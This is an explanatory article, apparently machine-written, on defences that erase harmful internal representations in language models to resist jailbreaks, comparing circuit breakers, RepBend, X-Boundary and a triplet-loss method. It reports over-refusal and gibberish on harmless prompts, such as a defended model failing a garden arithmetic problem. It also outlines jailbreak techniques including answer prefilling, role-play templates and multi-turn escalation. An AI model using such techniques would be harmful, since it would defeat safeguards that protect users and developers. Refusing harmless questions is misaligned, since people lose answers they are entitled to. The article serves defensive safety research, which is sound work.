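# Erasing harmful representations to stop jailbreaks: can harmful and safe activations be separated without damaging safe behaviour?

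## What it means to erase a harmful representation

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. One family of defences changes the model's representations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Researchers retrain the model so that the representations behind a harmful answer shift away from their original values, and the model no longer produces that answer even when a jailbreak has got past the refusal. This is usually called erasure, but the term slightly overstates the result, because shifting a representation does not prove that the knowledge behind it is gone.

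Erasing harmful representations is difficult because harmless questions about drugs, viruses or computer security produce activations close to those of harmful requests on the same subjects. Training that moves the harmful activations may also move the harmless ones, causing the model to refuse harmless questions.

### Activations as arrows

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, for the token, called its activation or representation at that layer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model used in much of the work on erasure, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each of them. The model uses the final layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-token answer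 therefore produces 300 vectors at every layer. Harmful representations are the activations that arise when the model processes a harmful request together with a harmful answer.

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 4,096. It would then be an arrow on a sheet of paper. To compare two arrows $a$ and $b$, researchers mostly use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

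which ignores length and depends only on the angle between them. It equals 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles (orthogonal ones) and −1 for opposite ones. Let the harmful arrow point due east. An erasure method turns it due north, so that its cosine similarity with its old self falls to 0. The later layers, which had turned an east-pointing arrow into a set of instructions, now receive something else, and a refusal or gibberish comes out.

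A harmless question on the same subject might have an arrow 20 degrees north of east, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original harmful arrow. If training rotates that whole region of the page by a right angle, the harmless arrow ends up at 110 degrees and the model loses its useful answer too. A space of 4,096 dimensions has ample room to move the harmful arrow, since 4,095 mutually perpendicular directions lie at right angles to any given arrow. The open question is whether training can move the harmful arrow without also moving the harmless one near it.

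Erasing a harmful representation means changing the model's weights, the numbers by which its layers multiply activations. Erasure methods commonly do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, an adaptation of rank 16 trains only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, preferred LoRA to adjusting the weights directly because training was more stable and preserved ordinary behaviour better. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, used rank 16 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and rank 32 for two Qwen models. LoRA may also alter safe activations that lie close to harmful ones, because the same product $BA$ multiplies every activation that reaches it, so nearly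 equal activations within a layer receive nearly equal changes unless the added weights are large.

### Why refusal training leaves the answer within reach

Developers normally teach a model to refuse by training its output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation use comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more probable.

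Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in the output this training takes effect. They took harmful instructions with harmful answers already attached and compared, token by token, the predictions of a refusal-trained model with those of its base model. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens of the answer and much less afterwards. They also found that a base model with no refusal training became far less harmful when they started its answer with a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill". Refusal training had mostly changed how the answer begins, so once a model has started a harmful answer, the rest is nearly as probable as it was before the training.

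Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the training data. People do not naturally write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then turns back, so supervised fine-tuning data contains none. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely generates the later text that a reward could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds another explanation, which is that generated text stays consistent with the text before it. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known condition of current models.

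Jailbreaks get past the opening of a model's answer in different ways. A single-turn jailbreak puts everything into one message, using a role-play template, a translation into another language, or a string of odd characters found by an optimisation program. Where the interface allows it, an attacker can also write the first words of the model's answer. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over a conversation. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the user asks several ordinary questions about how the US environmental regulator treats mercury compounds, and only in the last message asks the model to rewrite the material as instructions for the home. Most of these messages would be fine on their own, so multi-turn attacks are difficult for any defence that must tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

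New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a defender who trains against each one is always behind. Erasure instead alters the internal states behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argued in the circuit-breaker paper that these states do not depend on which attack led to the answer. Refusal training leaves them intact and reachable, but after erasure an attack can suppress the refusal and still produce nothing usable. For this to work, different attacks must lead to similar harmful activations, or training on some attacks will not cover the others. Those activations must also be separable from the ones behind safe answers, or erasing them will damage safe behaviour too.

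### From representation engineering to X-Boundary

The idea took about sixteen months to reach its present form. In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying models through their activations rather than through single neurons or circuits. It distinguished reading a representation, such as finding the direction in activation space that corresponds to honesty, from controlling it. Reading draws on an older tool, the probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations without changing the model. In March 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used control to remove hazardous knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks. By one description, its method, called both CUT and RMU, pushes activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject; Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects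 of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the target as a random representation. In June 2024, circuit breakers extended the approach from a few fields of knowledge to harmful output in general, and made each harmful representation orthogonal to its own original value instead of moving it towards a chosen target. X-Boundary, first posted in February 2025, added a training term meant to keep nearby harmless representations separate from those being erased. Its first version dealt with multi-turn jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues published it in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, with a title and abstract that also covered single-turn attacks.

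### Two questions about the same drug

A boundary-safe prompt is harmless but similar to a harmful one in words or subject. Lu and colleagues use this question as their running example: "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" Like a request for instructions to make methamphetamine at home, it names the drug and asks for facts about it. But a worried parent or a nursing student might ask about the health effects, and refusing to answer would fail them.

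Safe requests that only share words with harmful ones should be easier to separate from them than safe requests that share a subject. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, pair "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", which share only a verb. An answer about stopping a computer program contains no fact that would help a murderer, so a model that represents the meaning of the sentence should have little trouble keeping the two apart. The methamphetamine pair shares a subject. So do introductory virology and the design of a pathogen, where the safe answer may contain some of the same facts as the harmful one. Li and colleagues ran into this problem early. Their method preserved the model's knowledge of general biology and computer science but damaged its knowledge of virology and computer security, the school subjects nearest to what they were removing. They partly blamed the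 general encyclopedia text they used to keep the rest of the model unchanged, because it didn't show where hazardous knowledge stopped.

### Three boundaries

Papers on erasure often mention "the boundary" between safe and harmful representations. This can mean the line between harmful and harmless content, between refusing and answering, or between what a developer does and doesn't permit.

Harm and refusal do not always coincide, since a jailbroken model answers harmful requests and an over-refusing model declines harmless ones. Models also represent the two separately. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in activation space that controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse even a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested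 whether this direction represents harm and found that it does not. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay near other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the end of the prompt they lay near harmless requests that the model also answered.

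Clusters alone could not show whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, since it might answer a harmful request because it had misclassified the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and then pushed the activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse when the extra question is absent. Training methods have since built on this finding. *HARC* (2026), for example, couples the two directions so that an attack has more trouble suppressing one without the other. For erasure, the finding means that two well-separated clusters of activations may correspond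 to refusals and answers, and a defence can separate those while harmful and harmless subjects remain mixed.

What a model is permitted to produce is a policy decision, so it cannot be determined by measuring activations. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection to guide their list of harmful behaviours in *HarmBench*. A hundred of these behaviours involve reproducing copyrighted text, which is a very different kind of harm from helping someone make nerve agents. Developers also disagree about what to permit. When Röttger and colleagues told Mistral that one of its models complied with unsafe prompts, Mistral added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated. Permission can also depend on the user. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the public a model without the hazardous knowledge and give the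 original to vetted virologists and security professionals. Erasure within a single set of weights cannot distinguish between these users, because it alters the activations for everyone.

The training data determine the line a method learns between harmful and safe representations. The erase set contains examples whose representations should change, and the retain set contains those whose representations should stay the same. A person or another model sorts the examples into these sets. Zou and colleagues are fairly open about this in the circuit-breaker paper. They describe their target as content a model should never produce, and add that it is often content the developer specifically does not want.

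### What the tests measure

Two measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge, usually another model, marks as having produced harmful content. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Some collections of these harmless prompts are handwritten, and others are generated by a model, including the largest, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025). Standard ability tests make up the rest of the evaluation.

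| Test | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images | Compliance with harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak |
| XSTest | 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe contrasts | Over-refusal, mainly through misleading words |
| OKTest | Handwritten harmless questions from everyday situations | Over-refusal |
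| OR-Bench | 80,000 machine-generated prompts in ten sensitive categories, about 1,000 of them hard, plus 600 toxic ones | Over-refusal on sensitive subjects |
| PHTest | Machine-generated prompts that look suspicious but are legitimate | Over-refusal |
| WildChat | Real conversations with ChatGPT; the circuit-breaker test uses 500 non-toxic English requests | Refusal in ordinary use |
| MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects | General knowledge |
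| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | Step-by-step reasoning |
| HumanEval | Programming tasks | Writing code |

Gibberish fits badly into this scheme. A model whose harmful representations have moved may produce incoherent text that contains neither harmful content nor a refusal. Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and scored harm separately with a classifier. Together, these scores would correctly record gibberish as safe on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts a search for refusal phrases alone would count it as an answer. When Zou and colleagues ran the WildChat requests through models with circuit breakers, they therefore checked for refusal phrases and also measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model.

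## How the training methods move harmful representations

Erasure methods train with two copies of the same model, one frozen and one updated through LoRA. At every step, the training program runs the same text through both copies, computes a loss by comparing their activations, and adjusts the LoRA weights to lower it. Circuit breakers and the three methods that followed in 2025 differ mainly in how they measure the movement of an activation and which activations they try to keep apart.

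Write $h_0(x)$ for the activation that the frozen copy computes on an example $x$, and $h(x)$ for the one that the learning copy computes. The examples come in these kinds:

- $x_h$, a harmful request with a harmful answer
- $x_r$, a harmful request with a refusal
- $x_b$, a boundary-safe prompt with a helpful answer
- $x_s$, any example whose activations should stay put, which can include refusals and boundary-safe answers as well as ordinary conversation

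Three invented arrows of length 5 illustrate the arithmetic. In the frozen copy, the harmful arrow is $h_0(x_h)=(5,0)$, the boundary-safe arrow is $h_0(x_b)=(4,3)$ and the refusal arrow is $h_0(x_r)=(3,4)$. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the harmful and boundary-safe arrows, and 0.96 between the boundary-safe and refusal arrows.

### Turning the harmful arrow by a right angle

Circuit breakers combine an erase loss and a retain loss:

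$$L_e=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_h),h_0(x_h))\big),\qquad L_r=\|h(x_s)-h_0(x_s)\|_2$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The erase loss starts at 1, because the two copies agree, and reaches 0 when the harmful arrow is at right angles to its original direction, at (0,5) or (0,−5). Without the ReLU, training would continue past the right angle towards (−5,0), and a reversed arrow still holds the same information with the sign flipped. The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the old and new positions, so it measures changes in length as well as direction. If the boundary-safe arrow moves from (4,3) to (4,3.5), its retain loss is 0.5.

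Zou and colleagues write the loss for the older method, RMU, as the distance $\|h(x_h)-k\,u\|_2$, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $k$ is a large constant. They found that $k$ needed a lot of tuning. They also argued that a random target is unnecessary, because training an activation to be perpendicular to its original value, as their cosine loss does, is enough to make it useless to the process that produced it. In their experiments, RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Mistral-7B it converged and stopped more attacks than the cosine loss, but it reduced the model's general ability more.

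The cosine loss also doesn't specify where harmful activations should go, since each may settle anywhere perpendicular to its starting point. Zou and colleagues mention the refusal direction as a possible target but leave it to future work.

### Choosing examples for a model that already refuses

Zou and colleagues removed the request from some examples in the erase set and kept only the harmful answer. If every example had included a harmful request, the request would have put Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the state that normally precedes a refusal, and the model would then have processed an answer it would never have generated. Activations collected this way poorly represent those during a successful jailbreak. Removing the request bypasses the model's refusal without needing a jailbreak for each example.

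Training on so much harmful text could also damage the model's refusals. For Llama-3, the researchers added refusals to the retain set so that the model would still refuse plain harmful requests and erasure would act only if the refusal failed. Leaving the refusals out made the model harder to attack but less capable. Their Mistral model had no trained refusals, so they made neither change there.

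Zou and colleagues applied the erase loss to the user's request as well as to the answer, because this made the defence more robust. But the activations on the request form before there is any harmful answer, so erasing them probably raises the risk of also moving the activations of boundary-safe prompts that share the same words.

The erase set for circuit breakers contained short harmful requests and answers that an uncensored language model wrote when prompted, across many categories, excluding any whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench. The retain set contained UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary instruction-following conversations, and XSTest, so from the start circuit breakers trained on some safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Because the released circuit-breaker models trained on XSTest, a low over-refusal rate on it is weak evidence that they avoid over-refusal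 elsewhere.

### Pushing by distance instead of angle

RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced, borrows from activation steering. Steering changes the behaviour of a running model by adding a vector to its activations, typically the difference between activations on safe and unsafe prompts. RepBend puts differences between activations into the training loss instead. With the published weights it reads

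$$L=0.5\,\|h(x_s)-h_0(x_s)\|_2-0.5\,\|h(x_h)-h_0(x_h)\|_2-0.1\,S+0.3\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term is a retain loss. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as the harmful activation moves away from its original position. $S$ is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of new activations on harmful requests, so subtracting it makes them cluster. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on safe prompts have drifted from the original ones.

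The clustering term, which circuit breakers lack, covers harmful requests followed by either refusals or harmful answers, while the retain term keeps the activations for refusals near their original positions. Together, the two terms should draw the activations behind harmful answers towards those behind refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues describe the aim as a single "refusal-like" direction, which would let the model decline consistently instead of producing random text.

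Unlike the cosine loss, RepBend's loss has no lower limit, because it can keep falling as the harmful arrow moves further from where it started. Moving the arrow from (5,0) to (0,5) covers a distance of 7.1 and contributes −3.5 to the loss. Moving it to (0,500) contributes −250, although the arrow turns through the same right angle. Even moving it to (500,0) contributes −247.5, although the arrow doesn't turn at all. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that RepBend's distance terms can fall towards minus infinity, so whoever trains it has to choose carefully when to stop. Yousefpour and colleagues settled on 300 steps for Mistral-7B and 450 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after searching over step counts, learning rates and weights. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to these choices,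 especially the weights.

### Adding a term for the boundary

Nothing in either loss so far compares a harmful activation with a safe one. Both methods move the harmful examples, hold the safe ones, and leave it to training to find weights that do both. Lu and colleagues argue that this is why boundary-safe activations get caught up in the erasure. X-Boundary keeps the two circuit-breaker losses and adds the separation loss:

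$$L=c_eL_e+c_rL_r+c_sL_s,\qquad L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_r),h_0(x_b))\big)$$

The method uses three datasets. The erase set holds harmful requests with harmful answers. The retain set holds ordinary safe answers, boundary-safe answers and refusals. The separation set pairs each boundary-safe answer with a refusal to a harmful request.

$L_s$ compares the new activation on a refusal with the frozen activation on a boundary-safe answer. Lu and colleagues leave harmful answers out of it because they expect erasing and retaining together to move most harmful activations to where the refusals are. If so, moving the refusals away from boundary-safe answers also moves the erased harmful activations away from those answers.

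That reasoning assumes that the harmful activations end up where the refusals are, but neither $L_e$ nor $L_r$ contains a term that moves them there. In the two-dimensional picture, (0,5) and (0,−5) both bring the erase loss to zero, but one has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the refusal arrow and the other −0.8. With 4,096 dimensions, vastly more points bring the loss to zero. The model may still tend to land on refusals, since it has already learned to refuse the same requests, but this needs to be tested. $L_s$ directly trains a separation between refusing and answering, and it separates harmful content from safe answers only if the harmful activations do end up at the refusals.

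Lu and colleagues built the boundary-safe examples by sampling 500 prompts from OR-Bench, filtering them against the test questions, and having GPT-4o write helpful answers. One of the over-refusal tests also comes from OR-Bench. They searched in steps of 50 for the number of examples to use, and settled on 500 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 200 for Mistral-7B, 100 for Qwen2.5-7B and 50 for Qwen2.5-14B. The rest of the retain set is UltraChat and refusals that each model wrote.

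For the erase set, they added answers extracted by multi-turn attacks to the circuit-breaker data. To get these answers, they ran harmful conversations from SafeMTData, a collection built for multi-turn safety training, against DeepSeek's chat model and kept the replies that HarmBench's classifier marked as harmful. They then paired each reply with a single-turn version of the request, so the erase set contains what a multi-turn jailbreak produces but not the innocent-looking conversation that leads up to it.

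### One step, worked through

Take the three arrows and let one exaggerated training step move all of them. A real step moves activations far less.

| Activation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5,0) | (3,4) |
| Boundary-safe | (4,3) | (4,3.5) |
| Refusal | (3,4) | (0,5) |

The erase loss compares the harmful arrow with the original harmful arrow, and falls from 1 to $15/25=0.6$. The separation loss compares the refusal arrow with the frozen boundary-safe arrow, and falls from 0.96 to $15/25=0.6$. The retain loss rises from 0 to 1.83, the average of the distances moved by the boundary-safe arrow (0.5) and the refusal arrow (3.16).

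Two of the losses apply to refusals, and these two conflict. $L_r$ is lowest when the refusal vector is unchanged, while $L_s$ is lowest when the refusal vector has turned away from the boundary-safe vector.

The example also shows what can go wrong with an indirect separation loss. Both $L_e$ and $L_s$ have fallen, but the harmful arrow has rotated past the frozen boundary-safe arrow and is now closer to it in direction than before, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 instead of 0.8. If the harmful arrow eventually reaches the refusals, and they settle at (−3,4), $L_e$ and $L_s$ are both 0 and the harmful arrow is perpendicular to the boundary-safe one. If it stops at (0,5), $L_e$ is also 0, but the similarity to the boundary-safe arrow is still 0.6. Two dimensions exaggerate the difficulty, since with 4,096 the arrow could go around its neighbours.

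Whether such a step lowers the total loss depends on when it happens, because the weights change during training. At step $t$,

$$c_e=c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{\beta}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{\beta}$$

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues used $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=300$. At step 0, the erase and separation losses have weight 10 and the retain loss has weight 0, so the example move lowers the total loss from 19.6 to 12.0. At step 180, where training ends, the erase and separation losses have weight 4 and the retain loss has weight 6, so the same move would raise the total from 7.8 to 15.8. Most of that late penalty comes from how far the refusal arrow moves. Training can therefore disturb safe activations early on but has to restore them later.

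The schedule comes from circuit breakers, where training stops at step 150 with the two weights equal, at 5 each for Llama-3 and 2.5 each for Mistral. Lu and colleagues set it differently for each model, so the final balance varies a good deal:

| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Last step | Final erase and separation weight | Final retain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 300 | 180 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
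| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 5 | 300 | 180 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 10 | 600 | 180 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | 10 | 1,200 | 260 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

On the two Qwen models, the erase weight stays above the retain weight throughout. But the weights alone do not determine which loss dominates, because a cosine can never exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance that grows with the length of the activations. Lu and colleagues also use a proposition about clustered activations to argue that the separation loss makes training converge faster.

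### Relative distances and margins

Simko and colleagues compare harmful and safe activations directly. They start from the triplet loss, which came out of face recognition. A program there learns to place a photograph (the anchor) nearer to another photograph of the same person (the positive) than to one of somebody else (the negative), by at least a fixed margin $m$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(\text{anchor},\text{positive})-d(\text{anchor},\text{negative})+m\big)$$

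To apply this to erasure, let $\bar h$ be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch. Simko and colleagues use one triplet for harmful examples and one for safe examples:

$$L_H=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h(x_h),\bar h)-d(h(x_h),h_0(x_h))+m_h\big)$$

$$L_B=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h(x_s),h_0(x_s))-d(h(x_s),\bar h)+m_b\big)$$

The total loss is $0.5L_B+0.4L_H+0.9\,\mathrm{KL}$. Training should move harmful activations close to each other and far from their original positions, while keeping safe activations closer to their original positions than to the harmful cluster.

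The margins are $m_h=1500$ and $m_b=500$. Suppose a harmful activation is 200 from the cluster's centre and 900 from its old position. Its loss is $200-900+1500=800$. If it is still 200 from the centre when it gets 1,700 from its old position, the loss reaches 0 and training stops pushing it. The margin therefore keeps the loss from falling without limit, which RepBend has nothing to prevent. The distance is a balanced mix of straight-line distance and cosine distance ($1-\cos$). If "balanced" means equal weights, the cosine part can hardly matter, because it never exceeds 2 and the margins are 500 and 1,500.

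A margin also lets safe activations drift somewhat without increasing the loss. With a margin of 500 and the harmful cluster 600 away, a safe activation can drift by up to 100 without penalty, because $100-600+500=0$. The circuit-breaker retain loss would penalise any drift. Simko and colleagues accept this drift, arguing that the new activations need not match the old ones exactly as long as the most probable next tokens stay much the same. The KL term, which has the largest weight of the three loss terms, is meant to preserve those tokens.

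The triplet-loss method takes its safe examples from UltraChat, whose conversations cover subjects such as art, history, politics and technology. Few of these are likely to resemble a question about methamphetamine. The method compares safe and harmful activations directly, but mostly on prompts far from the boundary. X-Boundary uses prompts near the boundary, but compares their activations with harmful ones only indirectly, through refusals. Mathematically, the triplet loss could be combined with X-Boundary's prompts.

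Simko and colleagues looked for difficult examples on the harmful side instead. Like Zou and colleagues, they worried that plain harmful requests mostly put a safety-trained model into a refusing state, so they attacked the model during training. They inserted a small linear module between two layers, trained it to make harmful answers more probable, and collected the resulting activations. Every 30 steps they trained a new module at a random layer between 0 and 20, and they updated it at every other step in between. These activations made up 30% of the harmful ones, and the other 70% came from the ordinary data.

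They call the results hard negatives, meaning harmful activations that closely resemble safe ones. However, the module's training loss rewards only the probability of the harmful answer, not resemblance to safe activations. The attack may well pass through activations that look safe, since the defence leaves only those alone, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

### Four properties, and a proof

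Simko and colleagues list four properties that a defended model's activations should have, and record which losses contain a term for each.

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safe activations resemble the old safe ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New harmful activations differ from the old harmful ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New safe activations differ from the new harmful ones | No | No | Yes |
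| New harmful activations resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |

A "No" means that the loss has no term for the property, though training might still produce it. Simko and colleagues did not classify X-Boundary. By the same test, its loss has terms for the properties in the top two rows, an indirect term for separating safe activations from harmful ones, and no term for clustering harmful activations.

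They also set out to prove that circuit breakers and RepBend are special cases of the triplet loss. Their general form allows a different distance function in each of the four places, including one that always returns 0. To recover circuit breakers, set both distances to $\bar h$ to 0. Measure the drift of safe activations in a straight line with no margin, which leaves the retain loss. Then measure the movement of harmful activations by cosine distance with a margin of 1:

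$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0-(1-\cos)+1\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos)=L_e$$

The proof for RepBend leaves out the KL term and takes two more moves. RepBend's endless push away from the old position becomes a margin so large that the ReLU never reaches 0. The clustering term takes some algebra. Scale $n$ activations to length 1 and let $\mu$ be their average. The average cosine similarity over all pairs is then

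$$\frac{n\|\mu\|^2-1}{n-1}$$

and the average cosine distance from the activations to $\mu$ is $1-\|\mu\|$. Both depend only on the length of $\mu$, and one rises whenever the other falls, so the arrangement that is best for one is best for the other. They are not the same function, though, and training on one would pull with a different strength from training on the other. For circuit breakers the match is exact. For RepBend it holds in the weaker sense that the clustering terms favour the same arrangements.

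### Layers, data and cost

| | Circuit breakers | RepBend | X-Boundary | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | 10 and 20 | All for safe text, 20 to the last for harmful text | 10, 20, 30 and 40, where the model has them | 20 to 31 |
| LoRA rank | 16 for Llama-3 and Mistral, as Lu and colleagues reproduced it | 16 | 16 for Llama-3 and Mistral, 32 for Qwen | 16 |
| Data | Synthetic harmful pairs; UltraChat, XSTest and refusals | 10,000 examples from each of three datasets | Circuit-breaker and multi-turn harmful pairs; UltraChat, refusals and 50 to 500 boundary-safe pairs | 10,000 safe and 10,000 harmful examples |
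| Steps | 150 | 300 or 450 | 180, or 260 for Qwen2.5-14B | 1,100 |
| Hardware and time | 20 minutes on one A100 | – | One A100, or four for Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 12 hours on one H200, with hard negatives |

The A100 and H200 are Nvidia data-centre chips, and the H200 is newer and faster. All four methods used batches of 16, except that Lu and colleagues used batches of 8 for Qwen2.5-14B. RepBend and the triplet loss drew their harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two public collections that include both jailbreak prompts and plain requests. For WildJailbreak, Yousefpour and colleagues paired a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request, using an uncensored model to produce the harmful answer. These pairs let training contrast refusing and complying directly.

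Researchers chose layers based on different guesses about where harmful answers form. Zou and colleagues put LoRA only into layers 0 to 20, so the last third of Llama-3-8B-Instruct keeps its original weights and processes the output of the altered layers. Yousefpour and colleagues assumed that the middle and later layers contribute most to the model's output. They tried early, middle and late layers, and found the largest gain from layer 20 upwards.

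On models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, circuit breakers and X-Boundary take little compute by the standards of language-model training. The triplet loss takes more because the attack module has to be updated as the defence changes, and Simko and colleagues warn that this may limit its use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their whole project, including tests, took about 2,000 GPU hours.

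### Refusal or gibberish

A defended model should refuse a plain harmful request, since training preserved its refusals. The effect of erasure appears when an attack gets past those refusals. Zou and colleagues report that an attacked model often starts a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before giving any useful information. The lapse can come early or late. When they began Mistral-7B's answer with the opening words of instructions for making methamphetamine, its activations had already shifted by the time it had processed those words. When they put hyphens between the letters of the drug's name, the activations shifted only after the model had begun to write.

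Yousefpour and colleagues saw both refusal and random text on one request, for an email that would trick somebody into clicking a link. Their RepBend model refused the request, but when they forced it to begin with the first words of a complying email, it continued with random tokens, each chosen with low confidence. RepBend's clustering term should draw harmful activations towards refusals, yet the model still produced noise once the answer was under way. This counts against the assumption behind X-Boundary's separation loss, that erased activations mostly end up at refusals, but it is a single example from a different method.

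X-Boundary also makes models produce gibberish, at least reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Lu and colleagues tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Given a request about holding a commercial flight hostage, the undefended model worked through the planning in its chain of thought, then declined in its final answer. With X-Boundary, the chain of thought broke down into a few words repeated over and over.

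Lu and colleagues put a rule-based filter behind the model to deal with this. It detects gibberish, cuts the chain of thought short and replaces the response with a refusal. The user sees an ordinary refusal, but it comes from the filter rather than the model's weights. Zou and colleagues suggest something similar for circuit breakers. A probe could monitor the activations, stop the model when erasure is triggered, and tell the user that the request was flagged as harmful.

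A filter that replaces gibberish with a refusal makes the output tidier but doesn't make the erasure more accurate. Simko and colleagues give examples of RepBend's Llama model failing on school arithmetic. One problem was to find the total number of insects in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. The model restated the problem, began to halve 50, and then produced a string of broken syllables. With the filter, the model would have refused to answer this harmless question.

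## What theory says about separating harmful from safe activations

A boundary between harmful and safe activations almost certainly exists for any fixed set of a few thousand examples, and this is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that the boundary will hold for new prompts, or that training will find it without disturbing nearby safe activations.

### Splitting a training set is easy

The simplest boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line across a page. Thomas Cover, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), counted how many ways of giving $N$ points one of two labels a hyperplane through the origin can separate. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them point in independent directions, the number is

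$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For four points on a page this gives $2(1+3)=8$ of the 16 possible labellings. When $N$ is no larger than $d$, it gives all $2^N$ of them. At $N=2d$ it gives exactly half.

The share of labellings of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions that a hyperplane can separate equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $d$ is large, this share drops suddenly as $N$ passes $2d$. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling of 4,096 points, more than 99.99% of the labellings of 7,800 points, half of those of 8,192, and fewer than 0.01% of those of 8,600.

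A hyperplane would perfectly separate the activations of XSTest's 450 prompts even if the prompts were labelled at random. A probe's success at separating a few hundred harmful and harmless training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents harm. Only its accuracy on new prompts can provide that evidence.

Real activations may not be in general position. If they all lie in a 200-dimensional subspace, the formula should use 200 instead of 4,096. If each token counts as a point, rather than each prompt, 500 answers of 300 tokens each produce 150,000 points, far too many for a hyperplane to separate under most labellings.

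Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, show that a classifier can separate its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. They trained two image classifiers on the same photographs in ten classes, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images, the first was wrong 12.9% of the time and the second 89.7%, about the error rate of random guessing.

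They also proved a bound on the error for new examples. For a classifier working on fixed activations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le \hat R_\gamma+\mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{\mathrm{Lip}_c}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{Var}_{m_c}\right]+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

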